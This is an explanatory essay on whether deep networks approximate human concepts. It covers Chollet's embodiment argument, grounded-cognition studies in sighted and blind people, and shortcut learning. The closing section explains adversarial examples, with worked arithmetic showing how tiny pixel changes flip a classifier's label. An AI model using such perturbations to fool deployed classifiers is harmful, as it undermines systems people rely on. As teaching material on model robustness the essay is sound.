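# Why deep networks approximate human concepts: sensory grounding, learned mappings and trust

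## The argument and its terms

Deep learning makes computer programs from examples instead of written rules. Engineers collect inputs, such as photographs or passages of text. A training procedure then adjusts a program, called a deep network, until it produces the outputs the engineers want, such as the label "dog" for a picture of a dog or the next word in a sentence. These networks now recognise images, translate, write and answer questions. Nearly all of this work uses categories that people invented, so it matters how closely a network's version of a category matches the human one.

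A well-known argument holds that deep networks cannot come very close to human concepts, because people get their concepts from living in bodies and networks have no bodies. François Chollet, the engineer who wrote Keras, a popular software library for building networks, made this argument in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), an essay adapted from his textbook for the Keras blog. He wrote that human understanding of images, sounds and language rests on sensorimotor experience, the experience of perceiving and acting. Because networks lack this experience, he argued, they cannot understand their inputs in any way a human could relate to. By annotating many examples, people can train a network to map data to human concepts on those examples, but he called the result "just a simplistic sketch of the original model in our minds". He warned that networks will "break in the most absurd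 ways" when given anything that deviates from their training data.

Watson and Chollet (2025) repeat the passage almost word for word in chapter 19 of *Deep Learning with Python, Third Edition*, the current version of the textbook. They dropped a phrase about "embodied earthly creatures" and added a warning that models will take any shortcut available to fit their training data. Where the 2017 version has people "annotating" examples, the 2025 version has them "feeding" examples to the model. This widens the claim, because annotation means that a person labels each example, and many newer networks learn without labels. Language models, for instance, learn to predict text, and *What is deep learning*, the book's opening chapter, explains that they take their targets from the input itself. Human concepts then reach the network through the way people write, and the criticism that it ends up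 with a sketch now covers chatbots as well as image classifiers.

### What a network does

A small classifier in *Image classification*, another chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, makes the mechanism concrete. It takes a colour photograph and decides between cat and dog. The photograph measures 180 by 180 pixels with three colour values for each pixel, so what enters the network is 97,200 numbers. A list of numbers like this is a vector. The network passes it through a chain of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The simplest kind of layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of numbers *W*, adds a list of numbers *b*, and replaces every negative result with zero:

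output = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

The numbers in *W* and *b* are the layer's weights. Most of the cat-and-dog classifier consists of layers that apply much the same operation to three-by-three windows of the image, using the same weights for every window. Early layers detect edges and textures, and later ones detect combinations of these, such as eyes and ears. After five of these layers, the network averages the result into 512 numbers, and a last layer combines those into a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of one class rather than the other. The network has 1,569,089 weights in total.

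The network's weights start out random, so its first outputs are useless. During training, a formula called the loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels on a batch of pictures, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. These steps repeat many times on 2,000 labelled photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. When training ends, the weights are fixed and define a learned mapping, a function that gives an output for every possible list of 97,200 numbers. Only a tiny fraction of those lists look like photographs of anything, and even fewer look like photographs of pets.

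### Concepts, representations and unfamiliar inputs

A concept, as the term is used here, lets a person or a system sort things into a kind, draw inferences about them and use the word for them. Someone with the concept of a dog can pick one out in a photograph or recognise one by its bark in the dark. They also expect it to need food and know that it might bite. The classifier does some of the sorting, but it doesn't draw inferences or use the word. Even its sorting is narrow, because its last layer can only produce a number on a scale from cat to dog, even for a picture of a teapot.

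The 512 numbers near the end of the chain are the classifier's representation of a picture, the vector that encodes the input internally. The choice of encoding affects how easy a task is. *What is deep learning* uses colour as an example. Selecting all the red pixels is easy when each pixel is stored as amounts of red, green and blue, while reducing the saturation is easier when each is stored as hue, saturation and brightness. Training searches for an encoding that makes the required decision easy. An encoding that distinguishes two classes of pet photograph may leave out most of what people know about either animal.

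The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases from which the training examples came, which here means ordinary snapshots of pets, in the poses, rooms and light in which people tend to photograph them. A new snapshot of the neighbour's spaniel belongs to that distribution even though the network has never processed it. A charcoal drawing of a cat and an X-ray of a dog are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind that was absent or very rare in training. Chapter 19 of *Deep Learning with Python* gives the example of a sofa with a leopard-skin print, which a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, will label as a leopard. The book attributes the error to a lack of sofas in the training data. That is probably too simple, since the standard list of ImageNet classes includes "studio couch", and it may have been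 the print that was rare. Either way, spots in that pattern nearly always appear with a leopard in ImageNet's photographs, so they look like a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what people mean by the concept.

Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or representation to the things it is about. The argument relies on one kind, sensorimotor grounding, which connects a concept to the experience of perceiving and acting. People get that experience through embodiment, which means having a body that senses, acts and has internal states such as hunger or pain.

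### The argument in steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Human concepts have their grounding in sensing and acting.
2. Networks lack that grounding.
3. Training fits a mapping to a finite set of examples.
4. So the mapping only approximates the human concept.
5. So it departs from the concept on unfamiliar inputs.
6. So people should not trust it in open-ended settings, where nobody can list in advance what will turn up.

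Chollet asserts the first five claims more or less outright. The sixth is the practical lesson, and he is milder about it than some who repeat the argument. He tells practitioners never to believe that a network understands its task, but he also calls deep learning a game-changer for essentially every industry.

Step 1 is a claim about human psychology, so experiments on people can provide evidence about it. Step 2 describes how engineers have built particular systems, so it can fit some systems better than others. A text-only language model has received no sensor data. The cat-and-dog classifier has received camera images but has never moved a camera, while a network that steers a robot receives camera images and acts on them. Step 3 just describes how training works.

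The later steps do not follow from the earlier ones alone. A mapping can be an approximation and still be accurate on unfamiliar inputs. A straight line fitted to ten readings from a spring balance will stay accurate for weights well beyond those ten, because the spring stretches in proportion to its load, up to a point. Step 5 therefore needs the further premise that training has failed to capture whatever rule holds outside the examples. Step 6 needs still more premises, because how far to trust a fallible system depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive, how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone would notice it, and how well a person would do in the same position.

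### Two explanations of the same failures

The main difficulty is that step 3 can produce steps 4 and 5 without steps 1 and 2. Any learner that fits a function to a limited set of examples ends up with an approximation, which may be wrong outside the region where it was fitted. This is true whether or not the learner has a body. Missing embodiment and finite training data are therefore rival explanations, and the leopard-print sofa example doesn't help decide between them.

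Most of Chollet's own textbook works with finite data alone. *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter on why models fail to generalize, describes an experiment with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixel values. One copy of the data has 784 random numbers added to every image, and a second copy has 784 zeros added instead. Neither addition contains any information about the digits. The same network is then trained on each copy, and the one that received the random numbers ends up about one percentage point less accurate on held-back images, because it has learned chance correlations between the noise and the labels. Neither network has a body, so the difference must come from the data.

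The same chapter gives an example with an embodied learner. Someone who has met only two orange tabby cats, both antisocial, may well conclude that orange cats in general are antisocial. This person has eyes and hands but still overgeneralizes from a sample of two, much as a text classifier may treat the word "cherimoya" (an Andean fruit) as a sign of a bad review because the one training text that mentioned it was negative.

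The cat-and-dog classifier supports the same conclusion. Trained from scratch on its 2,000 photographs, it classifies 78.6% of new test pictures correctly. Randomly flipping, rotating and zooming the training pictures, together with a technique that blanks out parts of the internal vector during training, raises this to 83.9%. Building instead on a larger network already trained on ImageNet raises it to 98.5%. This eliminates more than nine-tenths of the original errors without giving any network a body. The larger network also has a different design, so the additional data may not account for all of the improvement. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so these results show improvement on familiar kinds of input but don't measure performance on drawings or X-rays.

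Chollet also describes a thought experiment, in both versions, that is in tension with the embodiment explanation. Suppose a network controlled a human body and had to learn to get around a city without being hit by cars. He writes that it would have to die thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, and that in a new city it would have to relearn most of what it knew. This network senses and acts through a body, but in his account it lacks the capacity to build abstract models of situations it has never met. People use that capacity for what he calls extreme generalization, in contrast to the local generalization of networks. A thought experiment cannot establish what such a network would do, but this one suggests that Chollet himself does not think a body would be enough.

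Defenders of embodiment can reasonably reply that a body is also a very good source of data. A child can walk round a dog, pull its tail and see what happens, while the classifier gets 2,000 still photographs that other people chose to take. On this view, networks have limited data partly because they have no bodies. But this reply weakens the case that a body is necessary. If a body matters because it provides varied and well-chosen examples, other sources might provide them too, and the gap between network and human concepts becomes a matter of degree that engineers can work to reduce.

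The two explanations make different predictions. If missing embodiment causes the failures, they should cluster in concepts with a large bodily component, such as weight, texture or pain. They should persist however much text or however many pictures a network gets, but become less common when it has sensors and can act. If finite data is the cause, failures should become rarer as the examples become more varied, whatever their source, and should be just as common in subjects where the body seems to matter little. Arithmetic is one such subject, and according to chapter 19, a network trained on hundreds of thousands of written sums becomes very accurate but keeps making occasional errors. Chollet attributes these errors to a third cause, the poor fit between smooth functions and step-by-step rules such as carrying a digit. The two explanations are hard to test separately because giving a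 network a camera adds both grounding and a great deal of data.

### Reference, resemblance and reliability

What networks lack, in Chollet's wording, is understanding, and the word covers three separate questions.

One question is whether anything inside the network stands for dogs or merely varies when the picture varies. This is the modern form of the symbol grounding problem, the puzzle of how symbols inside a machine could be about anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) separates several notions of grounding, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists five of these: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Referential grounding makes a representation stand for a particular thing or kind in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that sensorimotor grounding connects one representation to another within the same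 system, such as the word "dog" to a stored look and feel of dogs. It leaves open how that stored look and feel connects to actual dogs. So even a full proof of steps 1 and 2 would not show that a network's representations fail to refer. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) goes further and allows that a being with no senses at all could have thoughts with conditions under which they are true.

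Resemblance concerns whether the network sorts and arranges things as people do, for instance whether it puts dogs closer to wolves than to cats and confuses the things that people confuse. Chollet is talking about resemblance when he calls the learned mapping a simplistic sketch. Reliability concerns only behaviour, meaning how often the system gives the right answer on familiar inputs and on strange ones.

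The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. A smoke detector is highly reliable, but its internal workings are nothing like a person's concept of smoke. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal "dog" has a healthy body and learned the word from real dogs, but classifies animals unreliably.

The best-known example in Chollet's essay illustrates how easily evidence about one question gets used for another. Someone calculates which tiny changes to the pixels of a panda photograph would most increase a network's score for "gibbon", and makes them. The picture looks unchanged to a person, but the network now labels it a gibbon. Chollet reads this as a sign both of brittleness and of a deep difference from human perception. The second reading is better supported, since two images that people can hardly tell apart receive different labels. The example is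 weaker evidence about reliability, because somebody built the image to fool the network, and it doesn't show how often the network will mislabel ordinary photographs of pandas. It is very little evidence about reference, because someone can have a concept and still misapply it. A museum visitor who asks a wax figure for directions has mistaken it for a guard, but still has the concept of a guard.

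## How human concepts draw on sensing and acting

Step 1 of the argument, that human concepts are grounded in sensing and acting, has a strong and a weaker version. In the strong version, nobody can have a concept without the sensory or bodily experience that goes with it, so a person who has never seen anything cannot have the concept of red. In the weaker version, experience supplies part of the content of many concepts, and people can learn the rest in other ways. The claim that networks fall short of human concepts simply because they have no bodies depends on something close to the strong version.

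### Perceptual symbols

In *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave the strong version a detailed modern form. He argued that people think with the same brain systems they use to perceive and act. Many cognitive scientists at the time assumed instead that perception passes its results to a separate system for thinking. That system was supposed to use amodal symbols, which don't resemble the experiences behind them, much as the word "chair" looks nothing like a chair.

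Barsalou's own worked example is a car, but the same steps apply to a flower. When someone bends over a rose, neurons in the brain's visual areas respond to its colour and shape, and others respond to its scent and the prick of a thorn. Attention picks out a few of these aspects, say the red and the scent, and memory keeps a record of the neural activity behind them. He calls this record a perceptual symbol. It isn't a mental picture, and the person need not be conscious of it. More roses, and later tulips and daisies, leave more records, which the brain organises into a simulator, meaning the stored knowledge and the processes that use it. In Barsalou's theory, this simulator is the concept of a flower. When the person later hears the word "flower", the simulator partly reactivates the visual and smell areas that responded to the real flowers. This simulation is always sketchy and varies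 with the occasion, and for someone with hay fever it may consist mostly of the feeling of an itching nose.

"Kick" works the same way but draws on different records. These come from watching other people kick, from feeling one's own leg swing, and perhaps from the anger that accompanied the kick, since Barsalou also counts bodily sensations and emotions as sources of perceptual symbols. A person who hears "kick" should then partly re-enact a leg movement.

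Barsalou wanted to show that a simulator could do everything a concept has to do. A person classifies something as a flower if their simulator for flowers can produce a satisfactory match for it. Anything the simulation adds to what the person sees, such as the scent of a rose behind glass, serves as an inference. Abstract concepts are harder to explain this way, and for them the theory relies on people's experience of their own minds. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* illustrates this with the concept of truth. Someone hears that there is a cup on the table, simulates the scene, looks at the table and notices that the simulation matches what they see. The experience of a successful match grounds the concept "true".

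Barsalou classed most neural networks as amodal. Training starts from small random weights, and the internal vector that represents an input depends on those starting values, so he regarded the vector's relation to the input as arbitrary. He made an exception for networks that use the same units for perceiving and thinking.

His case in 1999 was mainly theoretical, as he acknowledged, but he also cited evidence from patients with brain damage. Damage to visual areas tended to impair their knowledge of birds and other things people know mostly by sight, while damage to areas for movement and touch tended to impair their knowledge of tools.

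### Action words and the motor cortex

The motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement, is a good place to test the theory because the face, arm and leg each have their own section. *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex* (Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller, 2004) reports a study of 14 right-handed volunteers using functional MRI, which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. During the scans, the volunteers silently read 150 action words, 50 each for the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The researchers matched the three sets for length, frequency and ease of forming an image, and used rows of hash marks as a baseline. In separate scans, the volunteers moved the tongue, a finger or a foot so the researchers could locate the motor area for each.

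Each set of words produced extra activity in its own patch along the strip. The activity for arm words partly overlapped with the activity for finger movements, and the activity for leg words with that for foot movements. Face words activated an area next to the tongue area without overlapping it. Hauk and colleagues attributed this to their choice of words, since "bite" and "chew" involve the jaw more than the tongue. Ratings from eight people supported this explanation. On a seven-point scale, they rated the tongue's involvement in face words at 3.0, compared with 5.2 for the hands in arm words and 5.1 for the feet in leg words.

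The volunteers did not know the purpose of the experiment, and the researchers discouraged them from moving, so they are unlikely to have deliberately rehearsed the actions. But 14 people is a small sample, and the statistical threshold for the maps of word activity did not correct for the many places in the brain where a difference could appear by chance. The researchers also tested the three-way pattern in patches they had already selected from the same scans, which makes such a pattern easier to find. The evidence for the overlap with real movements is stronger, because they looked for it within areas identified by the movement scans and corrected for the number of places tested there.

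Later experiments also found that action language often engages the motor system, but their results differ on where. *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* contrasts the 2004 result with one from Tettamanti and colleagues, whose participants listened to sentences about mouth, hand and leg actions. Listening produced a similar body map in premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, but no activity in primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles. The task also matters, according to *At the Mercy of Strategies*, a review of such findings. In one experiment it covers, people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Simple motor verbs activated the sensorimotor area, but verbs such as "comprehend", which contains an old stem meaning "grasp", did not. This suggests that the response depends on what a verb means now, not on its form.

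A well-known behavioural effect has failed to replicate. In the original experiments, people judged sentences such as "Art gave you the pen" faster when they responded by moving a hand in the direction the sentence described, in this case towards themselves. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

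### Cause or by-product

Mahon and Caramazza (2008), in *A critical look at the embodied cognition hypothesis*, argued that even solid evidence of motor activity would not show that it makes up a word's meaning. A reader may first retrieve an abstract concept of kicking, and activity may then spread to connected motor areas. Similarly, a reader's mouth may water at the word "lemon", but this doesn't show that the salivary glands store its meaning. They also pointed to apraxia, a loss of skilled movement after brain damage. Some patients can no longer use a hammer but can still recognise and name one. They proposed that concepts have an abstract core, which sensory and motor information enriches.

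Barsalou replied in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (2016) that concepts partly reuse the systems for perception, such as those for colour and taste, rather than merely linking to them. He also accepted that conceptual processing draws on many other systems and does not reduce to perception. The disagreement is then about how much of a concept lies in the sensory and motor systems, and whether people need that part.

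Sensorimotor activity could be necessary for understanding, helpful but not necessary, or neither, a distinction that *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* takes from Ostarek and Bottini. Brain scans cannot separate these possibilities because all three are compatible with the same activity, so researchers have turned to stimulating the motor cortex. A magnetic pulse over the hand area makes a hand muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch indicates how excitable the area is. Oliveri and colleagues found larger twitches while people processed action words, as *Disrupting the brain to validate hypotheses on the neurobiology of language* recounts, but they did not claim that the activity was necessary. Buccino and colleagues found smaller twitches in hand muscles when people heard about hand actions, as Gianelli and Dalla Volta (2015) describe in *Does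 listening to action-related sentences modulate the activity of the motor system?* These opposite results make it hard to say what the motor cortex contributes.

Timing tests Mahon and Caramazza's reply more directly. *Effects of TMS on Different Stages* reports experiments in which researchers applied pulses 170, 350 or 500 milliseconds after a verb appeared. They found activity specific to action verbs only at 500 milliseconds, by which time a reader has normally retrieved the word's meaning. In primary motor cortex, at least, the activity seems to come after understanding. Premotor cortex may have a larger role, since *tDCS to premotor cortex changes action verb understanding* reports that applying a weak electric current there affects how people understand action verbs. That result fits the middle possibility, in which motor activity helps but is not necessary. *Why Language Processing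 Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions* offers another explanation, that these areas help people build a model of the whole situation a sentence describes after they have understood the individual words.

### Measuring the sensory content of words

Psychologists can also ask people which senses and actions a concept involves. In *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) collected ratings for 39,707 concepts, covering most of the words an English speaker is likely to know. Raters scored each concept on eleven dimensions, six of them perceptual: vision, hearing, touch, smell, taste and interoception (sensations from inside the body). The other five are actions with the mouth and throat, the rest of the head, the hand and arm, the foot and leg, and the torso.

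In the procedure described in *Sensorimotor distance*, participants rated how much they experienced a concept through each sense, or by acting with each part of the body, from 0 for "not at all" to 5 for "greatly". They could answer "don't know" for unfamiliar words. The 3,500 participants produced 12.3 million ratings, or about 28 for each word on each dimension, and agreed closely with one another. A word's profile is its list of eleven average ratings. The profile for "kick" would probably have a high number for the foot and leg, a fairly high one for vision, and numbers near zero for taste and smell. Each profile is a vector, so researchers can calculate the distance between any two concepts, for nearly 800 million pairs in total.

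For the Glasgow norms, which Scott and colleagues published in 2019, participants rated 5,553 English words on nine broader scales, including how arousing, pleasant and concrete each word is and how easily it calls up an image. These scales cover emotional content but don't show which sense is involved. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* points out that people's judgements of concreteness and imageability tend to give too much weight to vision and too little to smell. It also notes that ratings for individual senses better predict people's performance in tasks such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word.

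These norms measure how much sensory content people associate with a word, so researchers can use them as a human benchmark for language models. They provide little evidence about whether someone needs sensory experience to understand the word. A sighted person who gives "red" the top score for vision is reporting how they experience red, which doesn't establish what someone without that experience can know about it.

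### Colour knowledge without sight

People born blind offer a more direct test, and colour is the hardest case for the strong version because only sight detects it. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts John Locke's view that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but think "yellow" was a texture. It also summarises earlier evidence against this view. A blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that physical objects have colours and that only the eyes can perceive them, and blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to blue or green. In later work from the same university, which the National Eye Institute described in *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People* (2021), people born blind expected two bananas to be the same colour and understood why.

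Kim and colleagues looked for the limits of this knowledge. They gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, they counted how many people in each group had put the two together. They then correlated the resulting patterns between groups, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores to short descriptions that many speakers shared.

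| | Blind group with sighted group | Individual blind people with sighted group | Individual sighted people with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants agreed well about animals' shape and texture but poorly about their colour. Sighted participants consistently grouped polar bears with sheep and swans, or pigs with flamingos, while blind participants formed no such colour groups.

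Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from its kind. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should know most about colour, which was the easiest feature to describe, but colour produced the least agreement. Their errors also support the inference account. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, which is a reasonable guess about a mammal. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Such inference works poorly for colour because an animal's relatives are a poor guide to its colour.

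The study has two weak points. First, a colour can be easy to describe but rarely mentioned, since people seldom bother to say that a crow is black. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people discuss animal colours less than shapes, but they had not measured this. Second, they could not rule out Locke's idea that describing a shape helps a blind person more than describing a colour, because touch has already taught them what "round" means. Even if Locke was right, the results show that blind participants lack particular facts about colour but largely have the concept.

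This is a problem for the strong version of the theory. Barsalou wrote that people adequately understand a kind of thing once they can simulate it to a degree their culture accepts. A person born blind cannot simulate red, at least visually, but can reason about which things are red and why. Either understanding does not require simulation, or people born blind do not understand something they discuss competently.

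### Two codes for one fact

Brain imaging suggests how blind people manage this. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people. They compared words for things that only sight can detect with related words for things that other senses can detect, such as "rainbow" with "rain" and "red" with "square". The purely visual words produced more activity in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe, a region near the temple, in the blind group but not in the sighted group. Across the two groups, the same area responded more strongly to abstract words such as "freedom" than to concrete ones such as "cup". A blind person's brain therefore seems to handle "red" partly as it handles an abstract idea. Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind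 people learn about red "the way you and I learn about quarks".

The same region seems to hold colour knowledge in sighted people too. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared how blind and sighted people's brains encode the colours of familiar objects. Some visual areas supported this knowledge only in the sighted, but the left anterior temporal region supported it in both groups. Wang and colleagues concluded that people have two forms of knowledge about such things, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning. *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* develops this into a general framework. On this view, a sighted person's brain stores the fact that roses are red in two codes, one that draws on having seen roses and another that someone could acquire without ever seeing one.

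The two codes also seem to interact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system*, studied 33 stroke patients, most of whom had little damage to the visual colour areas themselves. In the scanner, the patients saw grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether the real ones were red. Patients with more damage to the fibres connecting visual cortex with the anterior temporal language region encoded the objects' colours more weakly in visual cortex and did worse on tests of colour knowledge, including one without words. All of them could still match the word "red" to a red patch. This is a correlation, and strokes damage many things at once, though the researchers controlled for the total size of the damage. "Requires" in the title is also too strong for brains in general, since Zhao,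 Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, report that monkeys, which have nothing like human language, also encode the typical colours of objects.

Evidence from people born blind also complicates some of Barsalou's original evidence. If visual experience explains why the brain responds differently to birds and other living things than to tools or places, that difference should weaken in people who have never seen. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 people born blind with 22 sighted people while they judged the similarity of words. The blind participants' brains still responded distinctively to words for living things. A category can therefore develop its own pattern of brain activity without the sense that most people use to learn about it.

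### What blindness leaves in place

People born blind lack sight but have several other sources of information, so none of this shows that people can form concepts without any senses. They can feel the shape of a banana, smell it and taste it before anyone tells them it is yellow. They walk, get hungry, burn their fingers and ask questions, and other people correct their mistakes. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that touch partly makes up for missing vision in how blind people represent concepts. Their brains also develop differently. Ostarek and Bottini note in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that regions sighted people use for vision respond to language in people born blind, which may give them extra capacity for language.

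When a blind person learns the word "yellow", they can relate it to many concepts they acquired through their other senses and through action. A text-only language model has no concepts acquired in these ways, so its position differs from a blind person's in more than degree. The studies of colour knowledge show that people can learn a concept without the particular experience that usually goes with it. They leave open whether anyone could learn all their concepts that way, and no experiment on people could settle the question, because every participant has a body.

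The evidence therefore counts against the claim that each concept needs its own sensory experience, but it does not test the broader claim that a thinker needs some sensory experience to have any concepts at all. That leaves the weaker version of step 1, in which the senses and the body shape part of the content of many concepts. The size of that part varies. Experience contributes a lot to knowing exactly what shade of brown a deer is, and less to knowing that two deer are probably the same shade.

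## How training fits a mapping to examples and what it leaves undetermined

Step 3 of the argument, that training fits a mapping to a finite set of examples, is the least disputed of the six, but it leaves open which of many possible mappings the network learns. In his essay for Keras, Chollet describes the network as "merely mapping training inputs to training targets, point by point", a far narrower task than its makers intended.

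### What training minimises

Training looks for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

average loss = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ*)

Here θ stands for all the weights, *n* is the number of examples, *xᵢ* is one input and *yᵢ* is its label. The network's output for that input is *f*(*xᵢ*; θ), and *L* measures how bad that output is. For a classifier, *L* is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the picture shows a dog and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

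The human concept of a dog enters this formula only through the labels. Somebody used everything they know about dogs to decide what each photograph showed, but the training procedure receives only their answer, one of two values. The cat-and-dog classifier has nearly 800 weights for each labeled photograph. For a language model, *xᵢ* is a stretch of text and *yᵢ* is the word that came next, so the writer's choice of word takes the place of the label. People also strongly influence the result by choosing which pictures or texts to include.

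The formula depends only on the network's outputs for the *n* examples. Any two functions that give the same outputs for those examples have the same average loss, however much they differ elsewhere. For example, a lookup table that stores the training photographs with their labels and answers "cat" to everything else has zero training loss. Engineers guard against this by testing on held-back pictures, where the lookup table would be right only half the time. But the held-back pictures usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so testing on them can't distinguish two rules that agree throughout that collection.

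*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were bigger and always appeared at the top right or bottom left, while the moons always appeared at the top left or bottom right. Sorting by shape, by number of white pixels or by position would therefore work on the training pictures and on new ones of the same kind. The network learned position, and it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape, the rule people would call right.

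When several rules fit the examples equally well, which one a network learns depends partly on its architecture, the way its layers connect. The star-and-moon network had separate weights for every pixel, which made position easy to pick up. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position as the cat-and-dog classifier does, could not have taken this shortcut. The result also depends on the random starting weights and on the optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size and direction of each adjustment. Two copies of the same network with different starting weights can agree on every training picture but disagree about a charcoal drawing. Researchers call the assumptions built into a learner in this way its inductive bias.

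### When the shortcut beats the intended rule

The three rules for stars and moons have the same training loss. In practice, a shortcut often has a lower loss than the rule people had in mind, so minimising the loss favours the shortcut.

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common in its training photographs, and has two cues. The animal's shape points to the right answer in 90% of photographs, because in the rest the animal is too far away or half hidden. The background, grass or sand, matches the label in 95%. Suppose also that, for a given animal, the cues go wrong independently of each other. A typical set of 1,000 training photographs then breaks down like this:

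| | Shape points to the right answer | Shape points to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label | 855 | 95 |
| Background does not match | 45 | 5 |

The best way to combine two independent cues is to add their log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that each is right. Shape has odds of 90 to 10, for a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and the background has odds of 95 to 5, for a weight of ln 19 ≈ 2.94. When the cues agree, the weights sum to 5.14, which means their shared answer has a 99.4% probability of being right. When they conflict, the weights differ by about 0.75 in favor of the background's answer, which has a 68% probability of being right.

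The best classifier for these photographs therefore follows the background whenever background and shape conflict. When the two agree, its answer also matches the background, so it makes the same decisions as a grass detector and gets 95% of the photographs right. A classifier that used only shape would get 90% right. Switching from background to shape would correct 45 wrong answers in the table and make 95 correct ones wrong.

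In a zoo where cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often, the classifier that uses the background would get 50% right, while the one that uses shape would still get 90%.

Changing the mix of photographs would help, but adding more of the original kind would not, because *n* does not appear in the calculation. If engineers replace slightly more than one in nine training pictures with pictures that have random backgrounds, the background's reliability falls below 90% and the best classifier follows shape. "Finite data" is therefore a loose name for the rival to the embodiment explanation, because a training set of any size can leave out the cases that would separate two rules.

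Real networks have made mistakes of this kind. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach. They also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the pneumonia rate there in its predictions. In *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (The Gradient, 2019), Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu describe a network that identified a monkey in the jungle as a person after researchers pasted a guitar into the photograph. It also identified the guitar as a bird. This was presumably because people carry guitars more often than monkeys do, and birds are more common in jungles than guitars.

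Models can learn shortcuts from text too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that the favourable ones mentioned "ambiance" and the unfavourable ones did not. A language model trained on them learned to predict praise from the word. The researchers knew what to test for because they had planted the shortcut, but users of a large model usually don't know what to look for. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a tool that searches models trained on images and text for associations that nobody anticipated. It finds them by frequency, so people still have to judge whether an association is harmful or merely true.

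### Adversarial examples and invisible features

A person looking through the training photographs can notice the grass. Adversarial examples, such as the panda photograph that a network labels a gibbon after tiny changes to the pixels, reveal features that hardly anyone would think to look for.

The arithmetic is easiest for a network that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, with a positive total meaning "panda" and a negative one "gibbon". A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 150,528 input numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker changes each by a small amount ε, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative, so that every change lowers the total. Together they lower it by

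ε Σ |*wᵢ*|

If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image file, the total falls by about 5.9. If the total is a log-odds score, a photograph first classified as a panda with 95% probability, a score of 2.94, is then classified as a gibbon with 95% probability. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.015 if all the weights had the same size. Deep networks are not linear, but for such small changes they are often close enough to linear for the same method to work.

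People find such changes hard to see. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to spot altered images. The researchers used a change of 1/255 to show participants how hard the task could be, and a change of 8/255 as their example of a heavily altered image.

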